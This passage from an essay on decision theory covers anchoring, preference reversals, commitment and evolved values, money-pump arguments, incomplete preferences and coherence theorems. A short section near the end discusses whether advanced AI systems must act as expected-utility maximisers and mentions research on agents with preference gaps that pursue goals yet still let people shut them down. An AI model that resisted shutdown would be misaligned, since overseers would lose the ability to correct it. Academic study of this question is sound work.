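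The best summary of the evidence on prices is *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), which pools 53 studies. The average correlation between the anchor and the price was 0.27, so the anchor accounted for about 7% of the variation in prices. In the original experiment, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. The average fell to about 0.21 for openly random anchors and rose to 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the product, such as the price another person had supposedly paid. Some of what looks arbitrary may therefore be people reasonably treating the anchor as information. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 results on numerical judgements of all kinds, also finds weaker or absent effects for random numbers. It finds weaker effects when participants have money at stake, whereas *Anchoring in Economics* finds no clear difference.

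So the claim that the same student would value a bottle at $10 or at $30 depending on chance events looks too strong as a general rule. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the MIT team, calls these events "historical accidents". But even a small effect counts against the idea that people have exact prices in their heads. It also raises doubt about what consistent choices prove. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembers her earlier choices, and makes later ones to match, will never violate transitivity. She could satisfy that condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without having had any definite preference when she began.

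*Humans don't generally have utility functions*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and argues that anchoring shows that people's preferences are inconsistent. People will pay more for a toaster if a more expensive one stands next to it, yet most would agree that an item they aren't going to buy should make no difference. The post concludes that they value the same toaster differently in the two cases. One commenter replied that such a person might have a utility function at each moment, but that it changes quickly for trivial reasons. This is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, though the commenter admitted that, over a longer period, it would be hard to tell such a person from someone with no utility function.

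### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a more direct conflict in 1971, in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of gambles like this one:

- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

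The safe bet and the long shot are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Participants first chose which gamble they would rather play in each of six pairs. Later they saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of the 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet over it.

This pattern is hard to fit to any single ranking. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but would sell the safe bet for as little as $3.50 and would not sell the long shot for less than $5. If her prices are accurate, the safe bet is exactly as good to her as $3.50, and the long shot is exactly as good as $5. Since she prefers the safe bet, transitivity implies that she prefers $3.50 to $5, which she obviously doesn't.

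Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists had used careless methods or weak incentives. In 1979 they published experiments meant to remove these faults, but the reversals persisted.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), traced most preference reversals to people overpricing the long shot. Because prices are in dollars, people give more weight to the $16 prize when they price a gamble than when they choose between gambles. On this account, their choices may well be transitive, and the error arises when they turn a preference into a price. That makes the result less damaging to the idea of a stable ranking, but more damaging to attempts to infer one from stated prices, which can give a different ranking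 from people's choices.

### From prices to lifelong loyalties

Little in most people's lives depends on how much they would charge to listen to a scream, and they have no earlier decisions about it to go by. But they have had many occasions to find out how much they care about their children, their religion or their friends. Even in the scream experiments, anchors seem to have changed people's prices more than they changed their likes and dislikes. When Ariely and colleagues asked participants to rank the sound against other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or having a blood test, participants with high anchors did not rank it as any worse than other participants did.

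Studies that follow the same people for years find that their values are fairly stable. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), examined survey data from American adults interviewed three times over four years. On most questions about beliefs and attitudes, people whose answers changed tended to move back toward their earlier answers, as if they had settled positions and sometimes misreported them. Lasting changes of mind were fairly rare. A survey can't show how people would act if their principles required sacrifices, but these answers do not seem to be made up on the spot.

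A stable value can also have an accidental origin. In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied the students of Bennington College, a new women's college in Vermont. Most of them came from conservative families, and most of their teachers supported Roosevelt's New Deal. Before the 1936 presidential election, 62% of the first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, but only 15% of the third- and fourth-year students did. Newcomb thought much of the change came from wanting to belong, because the most admired students were liberals. Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb traced the women about fifty years later and found them still well to the left of comparable women of their generation (*Political Attitudes over the Life Span*, 1991).

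These women could be a case of coherent arbitrariness, since their choice of college set a starting point and they stayed consistent with it for fifty years. How well the comparison fits depends on why their politics changed, because a college, unlike a social security number, supplies arguments and information. Many of the students first learned about unemployment and poverty at Bennington. If this is what changed their minds, their politics had an accidental cause but were also a response to reasons. If they only copied the popular girls, their case is closer to anchoring. The same woman may have done both, and fifty years later she probably couldn't say how much each had mattered.

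### Threats that pay because they look irrational

Some values seem irrational because they lead people to act against their own interests. Several economists and philosophers have argued that people can benefit from having these values.

The argument starts from a puzzle about threats and promises that Thomas Schelling analysed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People often threaten to do things they would rather not do, and if the other side knows this, they can ignore the threat. Schelling's solution is for the person making the threat to bind himself in advance. He imagines a house worth $20,000 to its buyer and $10,000 to its seller. Any price in between would leave both better off, so the buyer's claim that he won't pay more than $16,000 isn't believable. Then the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price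 of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The buyer gains by making higher prices worse for himself, because the seller must now take $16,000 or lose the sale.

People can't usually arrange a bet of this kind, but the economist Robert Frank suggested in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that their emotions can serve the same purpose. Suppose Smith wants Jones's $200 briefcase. If Smith steals it, Jones can recover it in court, but he will lose a day's earnings of $300. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he has no use for a local reputation as someone who prosecutes thieves. If he cares only about money, he will let the matter drop, since he would rather lose $200 than $300. Smith can work this out, so he steals the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones becomes furious when someone robs him and would gladly give up a week's pay to see the thief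 in jail, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones keeps both it and his $300.

The anger has to show. Suppose that a thief who recognises Jones's temper stays away, that this happens with probability q, and that any other thief robs him. The angry Jones then loses 300 × (1 − q) dollars on average for each thief he meets. A calm Jones loses $200 to every one of them. The temper pays if

300 × (1 − q) < 200,

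so more than a third of thieves have to recognise it. If fewer do, Jones would be better off shrugging.

Like the receptionist who reports a lost wallet, the angry Jones looks irrational only if we assume he wants nothing but money. Frank's more surprising point is that if someone who cared only about money could choose his own utility function, he would have a reason to choose one that includes something besides money.

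### Gauthier on cooperation

The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar argument about cooperation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compares straightforward maximisers, who cheat whenever they would gain by it, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return, even when they could gain by cheating. Suppose two people get 2/3 each if both cooperate and 1/3 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cheater gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

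Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let a be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and b the chance that one of them mistakes a cheat for a cooperator. Their average results are

constrained: 1/3 + (1/3)ra − (1/3)(1 − r)b

straightforward: 1/3 + (2/3)rb.

Constrained maximisers do better than cheats when a/b is greater than (1 + r)/r, where a is the chance that they recognise each other, b is the chance that they fall for a cheat, and r is their share of the population. If they make up half the population, they have to be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a cheat. If they make up a tenth, they have to be more than eleven times as likely. Gauthier thought that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their intentions better than chance but not perfectly, and that this is enough to make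 honesty the better strategy in a reasonably honest society.

He also argued that if it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, it is rational to act like one, even when one would gain by cheating. This bolder conclusion has met much more resistance. Parfit disagrees with it in *Reasons and Persons*, using an example he credits to Schelling. An armed robber tells a man to open his safe and threatens to start killing his children if he refuses. The police will arrive in fifteen minutes, and the man believes that the robber will kill the whole family even if he gets the gold in the safe. So the man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a short time. He then tells the robber that he loves his children and invites him to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police come. Parfit thinks the man was rational to take the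 drug, but that what he does under its influence is still irrational.

Parfit's example shows that a useful disposition can produce irrational acts, so Gauthier needs a further reason to think that keeping a costly agreement differs from raving at a robber. Frank doesn't need one, because his angry Jones wants the thief punished and going to court is a good way to get that. Gauthier's cooperators still want what they wanted before, yet they are supposed to be rational in turning down the option that would give them more of it.

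### How evolution could favour costly values

People don't choose their tempers by calculating how often thieves would notice them. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed that natural selection might shape such traits instead, and they built a model in which selection acts on preferences. In models of this kind, people do whatever best satisfies their preferences, including preferences for fairness or revenge. But the share of the next generation that has those preferences depends only on material results, such as food, money or safety, and not on how satisfied people are.

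Suppose the owners in Frank's briefcase example differ in how much they value revenge, and let v be the dollar value an owner places on seeing a thief punished. An owner whose briefcase is stolen gets −200 if he does nothing and −300 + v if he prosecutes, so he prosecutes if v is above 100. Thieves can see each owner's v, so they rob the owners with a low v, who lose $200 each time, and leave the vengeful ones alone. The vengeful owners hardly ever have to go to court, so they do better materially and their share of the population grows.

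The result depends on thieves being able to tell who is vengeful. If they can't, and vengeful owners are rare, thieves will rob everybody. Vengeful owners will lose $300 each time while the others lose $200, so vengefulness will die out. If vengeful owners are common but thieves still can't identify them, thieves will stay away from everyone. A calm owner will then be just as well protected as a vengeful one, and will lose a little less in any theft that does occur. In 2001, Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, showed for broad classes of games that when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, selection tends to favour people who behave as if they cared only about their own material payoff.

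Frank thought that people can detect such dispositions in real life because blushes, voices and facial expressions reveal them and are hard to control. With Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, he tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Small groups of strangers talked for up to half an hour. Each person then chose privately whether to cooperate with or cheat each of the others, and predicted what the others would do. People whose partners expected them to cheat did so more than twice as often as players in general. So people can apparently tell something about a stranger from a short conversation, although these players were students playing for a few dollars, who had little reason to practise deception.

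Selection should also favour people who look trustworthy but aren't, so Frank expected honest people and cheats to coexist. When cheats are rare, nobody checks for them, and they prosper. As they become common, people check more carefully, and honesty becomes an advantage again. If he is right, evolution can explain why some people are honest without implying that everybody will be.

In *Homo Moralis* (2013), Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found another way that selection can favour decent behaviour, even when people don't know each other's preferences. If people tend to interact with others who share their preferences, as relatives and members of small communities often do, those who behave decently will meet decent behaviour more often than others do. Selection then favours people who give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. The more likely people are to interact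 with others who share their preferences, the more weight they give to this.

These models may also help explain why people reject unfair offers at a cost to themselves, but they are much less informative about whether a person today benefits from her conscience. A temper that protected someone in a village where everybody knew him may only get him into fights in a city of strangers. Even where a disposition still helps people have more children, they may not want more children. The receptionist who emails the owner of a lost wallet may have a conscience because honest people made attractive partners long ago, but that would not make honesty a means to anything she cares about now.

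### Does explaining a value undermine it?

Knowing why someone holds a view doesn't usually show that the view is wrong, but it can make the person who holds it uneasy. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who studied philosophy at Oxford in his day generally accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those who studied at Harvard generally rejected it. He accepted it, and he suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. Both universities gave their students arguments, so he could not dismiss his view as mere conditioning, but he also could not explain why Oxford's arguments should have been better.

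Sharon Street, who defended the man indifferent to future Tuesdays, raised the same worry about all human values in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). It argues against realists, who believe that some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants. Street begins by observing that natural selection has deeply influenced what people value. People think they have reason to avoid pain, care for their children and return favours, which are roughly the tendencies one would expect in descendants of creatures that survived and reproduced. She then asks realists how this influence relates to the independent truths about value.

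If the evolutionary influences on human values have no relation to the truth about value, it would be an enormous coincidence if those values were anywhere near correct. Street compares this to sailing for Bermuda while letting the wind and tides set the course. The realist might reply that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth about value, but Street thinks this is a poor scientific hypothesis. Parents who felt that they had to feed their children left more descendants because the children got fed, and this explanation works just as well without adding that the parents were right.

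Street concludes that realism is false, and that what is valuable for someone ultimately depends on what that person already values. She does not conclude that people should stop caring about their children. If she is right, there is no independent standard that evolution could have caused people to miss. People can still criticise a value that conflicts with others they hold more firmly, and they might do so after learning that it came from copying the popular girls at college.

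Her argument also bears on Parfit's case against the Tuesday man. Parfit relies on the judgement that a pain matters equally whatever day it falls on. Animals that ignored injuries one day in seven would have left fewer offspring, so natural selection could explain why the man seems irrational to nearly everyone, whether or not he is.

David Enoch offers a realist reply in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010). He suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution led people to value things that helped them survive, so if survival is good, many of the things they came to value really are good. On this account, the link with survival makes their values agree with the truth, so their ancestors didn't need to perceive any truths about value.

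Street objects that such replies assume a judgement about value to defend judgements about value. The realist can answer that people also have to trust their eyes when they check whether their eyes are reliable. But the two cases aren't quite alike, because a biologist has to mention real leopards and cliffs to explain why good eyesight helped people's ancestors, but can explain why caring for children helped them without mentioning that it is good.

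Enoch's reply shows that realism is consistent with evolution, and that may be enough for a realist who is already confident that survival is good. It would be less helpful to someone who had begun to doubt her values because of their origin. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among these people could argue that the hive's survival is good, that evolution had led them to value what preserves it, and that they had therefore been lucky enough to evolve the right values.

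## Must an agent maximise expected utility to avoid being exploited?

People who got their values by accident can still ask whether those values are consistent. Many decision theorists think the answer matters in practice, because someone whose preferences violate the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can end up paying for something she could have kept for free. If this is right, even a Humean who refuses to criticise anyone's ends can tell people to have preferences that a utility function can represent. The argument is strongest against circular preferences and much weaker against people who cannot rank some of their options.

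### Paying to go round in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 whose dean has three contracts on his desk. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank costs her only a little money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean knows all this and charges $20 a swap:

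- She holds A and pays $20 to swap it for C.
- She holds C and pays $20 to swap it for B.
- She holds B and pays $20 to swap it for A.

She now has the contract she started with but is $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to offer her C again. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump.

The story assumes that she does not look ahead and judges each swap as if it were the last. It also assumes that she accepts every swap to something she prefers, and that she will pay for it. Without this last assumption, she could escape the dean by never paying for anything. Gustafsson defends it by arguing that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so she would give up some sum, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. Her preferences must also stay the same throughout, since paying to reverse a decision after a change of mind is not inconsistent.

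Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that, even with these assumptions, the argument only rules out cycles of strict preference. The theorem's transitivity condition also covers indifference. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar. She is indifferent between any cup and a cup with one more grain, but she would much rather have no sugar than 10,000 grains. She has no reason to pay the dean for a swap between cups she likes equally, so the dean cannot exploit her this way. According to Mongin, Gustafsson extended the argument to such cases by replacing the options with lotteries and adding a principle about when one lottery is better than another.

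### Looking ahead

The professor can protect herself if she knows in advance which swaps the dean will offer. She can see that if she accepted B at the second step, she would then pay to get A back, leaving her with A and $60 less. She would rather stop at C, so she makes only the first swap. She is not exploited, because she has paid $20 for a contract she prefers to the one she had.

Gustafsson's answer is to change the order of the offers. In the version he calls the Upfront Money Pump, accepting any offer ends the negotiation. In the dean's office it would go like this:

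- First, she can pay $20 to keep A.
- If she refuses, she can have B for free.
- If she refuses again, she can have C for free or keep A for free.

She again reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. At the second offer, she is therefore effectively choosing between B and C, and she would take B. So her first choice is between B and A with $20 less, and she prefers A even after the fee. She pays the $20, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing everything else. Gustafsson argues that with a longer series of offers, someone like her would pay over $1,000,000, provided that small changes in all the sums involved did not affect her preferences.

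Earlier money pumps for agents with foresight relied on the doubtful assumption that an agent who has just chosen irrationally would still trust herself to choose rationally later. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* avoids this assumption by using problems in which an agent who reasons backward will stop immediately. She never reaches the later offers, so it does not matter how much she would trust herself after a mistake.

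She could still decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then do it. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Gustafsson's pumps rule it out by assuming what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to do at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. A resolute professor violates this principle. At the last offer, she can have only A or C, and she prefers C, but she keeps A because she had planned to. Gauthier's cooperators are in a similar position when they keep an agreement after the other side has already done its part. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice, and it does have a drawback, because the professor has to turn down the contract she prefers.

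Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, questions whether we can use the professor's preferences to judge that she has done badly. For each of the three contracts, she prefers one of the others, so her preferences don't clearly settle which she should have ended up with. Thoma thinks the argument appeals to us because it relies on simpler desires, such as wanting money. The dean has taken some of the professor's money and given her nothing she wanted in return. But the professor could prevent this by going against her preferences at the crucial moment, or by changing them for an afternoon. Thoma concludes that only people who want their choices to be stable over time and across situations have a reason to get rid of the cycle itself. Most people probably want this to some extent, since it is hard to make plans without it.

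### A cycle that looks reasonable

Baumann argues that some cycles are not irrational at all. His example is Fred, who is choosing between a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 and a saltimbocca for $6. An extra $2 hardly matters to Fred, so he prefers the spaghetti to the pizza and the saltimbocca to the spaghetti. An extra $4 does matter, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca. Baumann gives numbers to the gains and losses from each change:

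| Change | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Fred sees every change as an improvement, so his preferences form a cycle. The cycle arises because he cares about two things, and doubling the amount of one of them, money, far more than doubles its importance to him. Baumann accepts that someone who compares fruit by taste alone must have transitive preferences to be rational. If such a person preferred a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana, it would be hard to understand what he was doing.

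Baumann replies to the money pump argument that a rational person would refuse to trade once he saw what was going on. He also says the argument begs the question, because it presupposes that people can always avoid intransitive preferences. He adds that many philosophers accept the coffee drinker's intransitive indifference, though he thinks one could build a pump against her just as easily. Finally, he argues that if the pump does reveal some irrationality in Fred, it is a kind Fred cannot help and nobody should blame him for.

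The first reply does not work against the Upfront Money Pump unless Fred is resolute, because he prefers to pay. The other replies are harder to dismiss, but Fred also has a problem that involves no trading. If all three dishes are on one menu, he would rather have a different dish whatever he orders. Baumann accepts this and says that people can only compare options in pairs. That seems a lot to concede to defend the cycle, since people choose from menus all the time. Baumann does show how a natural way of comparing things can produce a cycle. But once Fred notices that two sums he ignored add up to one he cares about, he has some reason to doubt his comparisons.

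### Options that a person cannot rank

Ruling out cycles is not enough to show that someone maximises expected utility, because the theorem also requires completeness. Her preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Suppose Nora has been offered a teaching job, A, and a place in an orchestra, B, and does not prefer either. If she were indifferent, a small change in pay would settle her choice. But suppose she also has no preference between B and A−, the same teaching job with $500 a year less, even though she prefers A to A−. She then has preferential gaps between B and both versions of the teaching job. Philosophers often describe such options as incommensurable or incomparable.

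This seems to leave her open to a loss. If she holds A and someone offers her B in exchange, she may accept, because she does not prefer A to B. She may then swap B for A−, and so end up with A− when she could have kept A. But unlike the professor's preferences, Nora's don't require her to make either swap.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule in 2023 that would protect her. Under this rule, she never chooses an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A for B, she refuses A−, because it is worse than A. She can end up with the teaching job at full pay or with the orchestra, but not with the teaching job at reduced pay.

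The rule also never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. To do so, it would have to forbid some option X because X is worse than A, which she gave up earlier, and leave her only with something worse than X. By transitivity, that would also be worse than A. Everything she could get by giving up A would then be worse than A, and since she knew what offers were coming, she would not have given A up.

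Thornley's rule violates Decision-Tree Separability. If the orchestra had directly hired a friend of Nora's with the same preferences, the friend could swap B for A− but Nora could not, even though they face the same choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this counts against the principle, which seems right in Nora's case. Her earlier choice only makes her refuse a job she does not prefer to the one she has, whereas the resolute professor has to refuse a contract she prefers.

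Gustafsson has changed his position on completeness. In a footnote to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (2020), he wrote that it seemed impossible to establish completeness by arguments about sequences of choices. Two years later, he claimed in a book to have a compelling money pump for completeness, but that argument needs the separability principle that Thornley's rule violates.

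### Several utility functions at once

Nora doesn't prefer either A or B to the other, and she isn't indifferent between them, so no single utility function can represent her preferences. A function that gave one option a higher number would represent her as preferring it, and a function that gave both the same number would represent her as indifferent.

Robert Aumann, who worked on utility theory without completeness in the 1960s, called the condition "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, quotes him as finding it hard to accept even as a standard for how people should choose. Later theorists represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Two functions are enough for Nora:

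| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A, teaching | 10 | 4 |
| A−, teaching for $500 less | 9 | 3 |
| B, orchestra | 5 | 8 |

Both functions rank A above A−, so she prefers A. They disagree about whether either teaching job is better than the orchestra, so she has a gap between each teaching job and the orchestra. A much larger salary could raise teaching to 18 on the first function and 9 on the second. Both functions would then rank teaching above the orchestra, so she would prefer teaching. Even when someone has a gap between two careers, then, enough money may change the choice.

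The same method works for gambles. If the agent's preferences meet suitable versions of the other conditions, she prefers one gamble to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility according to every function. Duarte extends this approach to acts whose consequences are quantum measurements. Each function then corresponds to a probability distribution paired with a quantum state.

The functions can represent Nora's preferences even if a question such as how much music matters to her has no answer. Perhaps she would settle it if she thought for longer, but the representation does not depend on that. Many decision theorists, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, require only that the gaps in a person's preferences could be filled without breaking the other conditions. Nora meets this requirement because each column of the table is one way to fill hers.

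A theory of this kind still needs a rule for what the agent may choose when the functions disagree. In *Ensemble Prospectism*, Kaivanto (2016) bases such a rule on all the consistent ways of completing the agent's preferences. Kaivanto designed it to resist weak money pumps, in which the agent's preferences allow a loss without forcing one.

### Do people have gaps?

Kaivanto says that preferences like Nora's, which a small improvement to one option does not settle, are common. Ariely and colleagues inferred rough price ranges from their pricing experiments, and these ranges are some indirect evidence for this. A student who would pay somewhere between $10 and $30 for a bottle of wine may have no preference between the bottle and $15, or between the bottle and $20, even though she prefers $20 to $15. If so, her preferences have the same structure as Nora's.

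But someone who always has an exact price, and whose price shifts whenever she sees a new number, could give the same answers. An experiment could tell the two apart only if it let people say they have no preference, or delay choosing, and then checked whether a small improvement changes their response. The later, smaller estimates of anchoring also suggest that any gaps between wine and money are fairly narrow. Choices between careers may be different, since people rarely make them often enough to learn what they prefer.

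### Is there a coherence theorem?

Whether completeness is required also matters to people who study the risks of AI. Many of them have argued that advanced AI systems will behave as expected-utility maximisers, because a system that did not would keep losing things it could have had. Levine (2026) states the idea cautiously in *Math for AI Safety*, saying that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to go round a cycle and end up poorer, so competition may favour agents that behave as if they were maximising something. Other writers have said that there are "coherence theorems" proving that any agent which does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would be better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

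Thornley argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid being exploited. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not imply that an agent which violates the theorem's four conditions will lose anything. Neither does Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities as well as utilities from an agent's preferences.

Other results do involve certain losses, but they are about beliefs. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. She will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She has spent $1.20 and will get back $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Her certain loss shows that something is wrong with her probabilities, but not that she must be able to rank a teaching job against a place in an orchestra.

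The complete class theorem, which comes from Abraham Wald's work in statistics, is closer to supporting the coherence argument. It concerns an agent that observes some evidence and then acts, without knowing the true state of the world. Roughly, the theorem is that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an act given the evidence, is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states. But the theorem assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences over the results, so it cannot be used to show that an agent must have them.

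Thornley's critics replied that every theorem has premises, and that it is unfair to say a theorem doesn't exist because people omitted a premise when describing it in English. If an agent has complete and transitive preferences, the complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility. One critic also offered a short proof that an agent has no cycles in its preferences if it names a price for every possible switch and no series of switches can drain it of money. Thornley accepted the proof. But an agent with a price for every switch has already ranked everything, and having no cycles falls well short of maximising expected utility. By the end, the two sides agreed about most of the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had only left out an assumption.

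*Let’s look for coherence theorems*, another forum post, puts the disputed claim in precise terms and finds a counterexample. A game has a hidden whole number. You can refuse to play and get nothing, or you can name a number. If you name the hidden one, you lose, and otherwise you win. Refusing is not dominated, because whichever number you name might be the hidden one. But no expected-utility maximiser would refuse. Let winning be worth g, losing cost l, and refusing be worth 0. If the number you name has probability p of being the hidden one, playing is worth

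(1 − p) × g − p × l,

which is positive whenever p is less than g/(g + l). There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, so some of them must be unlikely enough.

A commenter objected that someone who turns down every good bet because she might lose is obviously making a mistake. The post's author replied that whether to judge bets by their odds was the question at issue. The counterexample depends on there being infinitely many numbers. With only ten, all equally likely, someone who thought losing was at least nine times as bad as winning was good could refuse the bet and still maximise expected utility. The post says the claim holds for single-turn games because of the complete class theorem, but leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns.

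### Can an agent with gaps do well?

*Why Not Subagents* argues that any agent which avoids dominated strategies is a utility maximiser. Suppose Nora refuses every swap that one of her two functions ranks as a loss. She holds A, the teaching job, and knows that if she takes the orchestra job she can later exchange it for A+, the teaching job with $500 a year more. Her first function ranks the orchestra job below A, so she refuses it and never gets the raise. Thornley replied that this only shows she has a bad rule for choosing. If she looked ahead, she would take the orchestra job in order to reach A+, which is better than A.

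*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops this reply formally. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a certain loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain. The second standard is stricter, and Nora fails it when she misses the raise. He proposes a rule for choosing over time, meant to let an agent with gaps in its preferences avoid foreseeable losses of both kinds. He is interested in such agents because they might pursue goals competently and still let people shut them down.

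A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that an agent following the rule picks a plan when it is switched on, and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. This is a serious problem if we want gaps in a machine's preferences to keep affecting what it does, but less of a problem for the claim that rationality does not require completeness. Even if Nora sticks to one plan after choosing it, she had no preference for that plan over some of the others, and a small bonus need not have changed her choice.

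Another philosopher, Adam Bales, questions whether maximising expected utility is worthwhile for an agent. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, he argues that it can be burdensome and bring only limited benefits. They also cite Modibo Camara's result that, for many utility functions, no agent with realistic computing power could work out choices that satisfy the theory's conditions. An agent might therefore do better by accepting a small risk of meeting someone like the dean. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite work on how competitive markets can protect people whose preferences violate expected utility theory. If that work is right, Levine's point about competition may not apply everywhere.

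### Independence

Suppose someone violates the theorem's independence condition. She prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, but prefers a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Suppose she tosses the coin before choosing. If it lands tails, she goes to Amsterdam, and if it lands heads, she can choose Cardiff or Bangkok. Before the toss, she prefers planning to choose Bangkok, but if the coin lands heads, she prefers Cardiff. Whichever she then chooses, she acts against one of her preferences. Someone could also charge her a small fee before the toss to remove Cardiff as an option, although she could have carried out the same plan for free.

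Gustafsson's 2020 argument against such preferences needs only two assumptions. The first is that a rational person does not follow a plan when she prefers the prospects of another plan she could follow. The second is that rational preferences never force anyone to violate a requirement of rationality. A defender of resolute choice will reject the first assumption, at least as it applies after the coin has landed, and say that she should choose Bangkok because that was her plan.

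This argument rules out only outright reversals. Someone might still prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and be indifferent between the two coin tosses, or have a preferential gap between them. The theorem's independence condition forbids both. To exclude them, Gustafsson has to assume completeness, transitivity, and a version of the idea that people prefer things by some margin. He also has to assume that a lottery is better if it replaces one prize with a preferred one and makes none of the others worse. He uses a related argument, with fewer assumptions, against a well-known pattern of choices between gambles that Maurice Allais described.

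The full argument for independence therefore depends on completeness, as do the arguments for transitivity and continuity in Gustafsson's book. A person with gaps in her preferences can still have good reason to avoid cycles and reversals. But if Thornley's rule is acceptable, the threat of exploitation does not show that she must maximise the expected value of a single utility function.

### What consistency leaves open

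Even if all these arguments succeeded, they would establish very little about what anyone should want. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays has complete and transitive preferences, so the dean could not money-pump him. The same is true of someone who consistently prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise expected utility theory as a standard for both people and machines because it does not distinguish acceptable ends from terrible ones.

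The professor also can't learn from the arguments how to repair her preferences. She could put rank first and stop preferring the assistant professorship to the full professorship, or put salary first and reverse her other two preferences. Either change would end the dean's trades, but to choose between them she has to decide how much she cares about rank and money.

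## Can redescribing the options make irrational-looking choices consistent?

The professor in the dean's office could end the trades only by changing her preferences. Other people who seem to choose in circles can reply that their preferences are consistent and that observers have misdescribed their options. Adding detail to the description of an outcome can split it into two, so that choices that seemed to conflict turn out to involve different outcomes. Philosophers call this reindividuation or redescription. It shows that many sensible people are consistent after all, but it can also make people who don't seem sensible count as consistent.

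### The polite guest

A host holds out two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one her guest leaves. If she holds out a big apple and an orange, he takes the big apple. If she holds out an orange and a small apple, he takes the orange. But if she holds out both apples, he politely takes the small one. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, credits this example to the economist Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). With > for "preferred to", the guest's choices form a cycle:

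big apple > orange > small apple > big apple

Nobody would think him confused. He likes big apples, but not when taking one leaves his host with a small one. If we count "taking the big apple and leaving the small one" as a separate outcome, his ranking becomes

big apple, leaving an orange > orange > small apple > big apple, leaving the small one

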